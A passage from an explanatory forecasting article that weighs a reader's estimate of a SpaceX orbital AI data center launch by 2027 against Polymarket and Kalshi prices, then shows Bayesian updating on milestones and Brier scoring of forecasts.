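The 30% can't be compared directly with Polymarket's price, because the contract requires 100 AI chips and the space version has 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, as Udinmwen confirms. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an on-time launch would settle the market as Yes anyway, perhaps because voters count the ordinary processors, and that the chance of another company meeting the terms adds five percentage points. The reader's estimate for the contract is then 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.05, or about 12%.

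On 23 August, the day before Musk's post, a Yes share cost 25 cents, which implies a probability of 25%, twice that estimate. The implications of this gap depend on its cause.

| Cause | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Wording | Traders assume that SpaceX's satellite counts, so they put the chance of a launch on time at about 20% |
| Cost of waiting | The traders' real estimate for the contract is about 21% |
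| Thin trading | The price could be many points from what informed people believe |
| Reader's error | The chance of a launch is about 64%, or the chance that it counts is about 53% |

The last row shows what the reader would have to change to reach 21%. If other companies contribute five percentage points, SpaceX has to contribute 16. With the other estimate unchanged, that requires either a 64% chance of a launch on time (16 ÷ 0.25) or a 53% chance that the launch counts (16 ÷ 0.30). Since 64% is above the highest product in the table of conditions, a mistake is more likely in how the wording is interpreted.

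If the wording and the wait both matter, the price implies a 16% chance of an on-time launch, about half the reader's estimate. Traders could therefore doubt Musk's date more than the reader does, even though the contract costs twice what the reader thinks it is worth.

Thin trading has affected this market. In May, 22 traders had made 65 trades worth $569 in all, according to *AI data center in space by December 31, 2027?*. In June, Accrue, a site that collects market odds, showed Yes at 9.5 cents for the contract ending in 2026 and 17.5 cents for the one ending in 2027. The 8-cent difference is the price of a first qualifying launch during 2027. By 23 August the two prices on Polymarket were 2 and 25 cents, a difference of 23. The difference nearly tripled in two months, before Musk had announced his date, which is hard to explain by hardware news alone.

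How far to move towards the price depends on how well these causes explain the gap. With so little money in the August price, a weight of 20% is enough, which raises the estimate for the contract from 12.5% to about 14% (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 12.5). The reader should give the price much more weight if Polymarket states that 72 GPUs are not enough, people then trade hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the price stays at 25 cents. The ruling would cut the reader's own estimate to the five points from other companies, and a weight of 70% would then give about 16% (0.7 × 21 + 0.3 × 5). In that case, the reader should also look for information those traders may have, such as plans for a larger satellite or another company's launch.

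Kalshi's contract requires a megawatt, or about six satellites working together. If SpaceX has a 10% chance of reaching that in 2027 when its first satellite is on time, the estimate is 3%. Kalshi's May price of 6 cents becomes 2.6% after the usual correction for long shots, which roughly matches the estimate. That price is weak support, though, because it dates from before the satellite's design was public.

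### What to watch in 2027

Before the year starts, the reader can write down how likely each observation would be if the launch were going to be on time, and how likely it would be if not. Bayes' theorem then updates the starting estimate of 30%, whether or not the observation is made.

| Observation | Chance if on time | Chance if late | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if it does not |
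|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX shows a finished satellite by 30 September | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Starship carries payloads on three flights in a row without a failure by 30 June | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| The FCC has approved the satellite by 30 June | 90% | 75% | 34% | 15% |
| Musk repeats the date in June | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |

If the satellite is finished by the end of September, the ratio is 80 ÷ 20, or 4, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of 63%. If it isn't, the ratio is 20 ÷ 80 and the estimate drops to 10%. If Musk repeats his date, that again raises the estimate by only one point. If SpaceX itself moves the launch to 2028, the estimate should fall almost to zero.

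The rows in the table overlap, so applying every one in turn would count some evidence twice. Once a finished satellite is at the launch site, an FCC approval raises the probability less than the table suggests, because SpaceX would be unlikely to ship a satellite it could not launch.

For the 2028 claim, the most useful sign is a Starship upper stage that flies twice. Suppose the chance of seeing that by the end of 2027 is 85% if SpaceX will reach 100 MW in 2028 and 35% if it will not. The 8% would then rise to about 17% if an upper stage flew twice by that date and fall to 2% if none did.

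### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a probability was from what happened:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The table shows the scores for the 30% forecast and for an 80% forecast from someone who mostly believes Musk's post.

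| Forecast of a launch by the end of 2027 | Score if SpaceX launches on time | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

If the true chance is 30%, the cautious forecaster's score would average 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21, and the believer's would average 0.46. No other forecast would average better than 0.21, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate in either direction. The believer would still get the better score on this one claim three times in ten, and it takes dozens of scored forecasts to tell skill from luck.

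The market's price should be scored against the market's own contract. If SpaceX launches 72 GPUs in November 2027 and Polymarket settles No, a price of 25 cents scores 0.06 and the reader's 30% for Musk's claim scores 0.49. The price would look far more accurate, even though the two are forecasts of different events.

The date of the forecast matters as well. Anyone can say 2% in December 2027 after SpaceX has postponed the launch. Averaging the score over time prevents a late forecast from hiding an earlier mistake. If there is no launch, a reader who says 30% from January to September and 10% from October to December scores (9 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.01) ÷ 12, or 0.07. The believer who stays at 80% until September and then drops to 10% scores 0.48.
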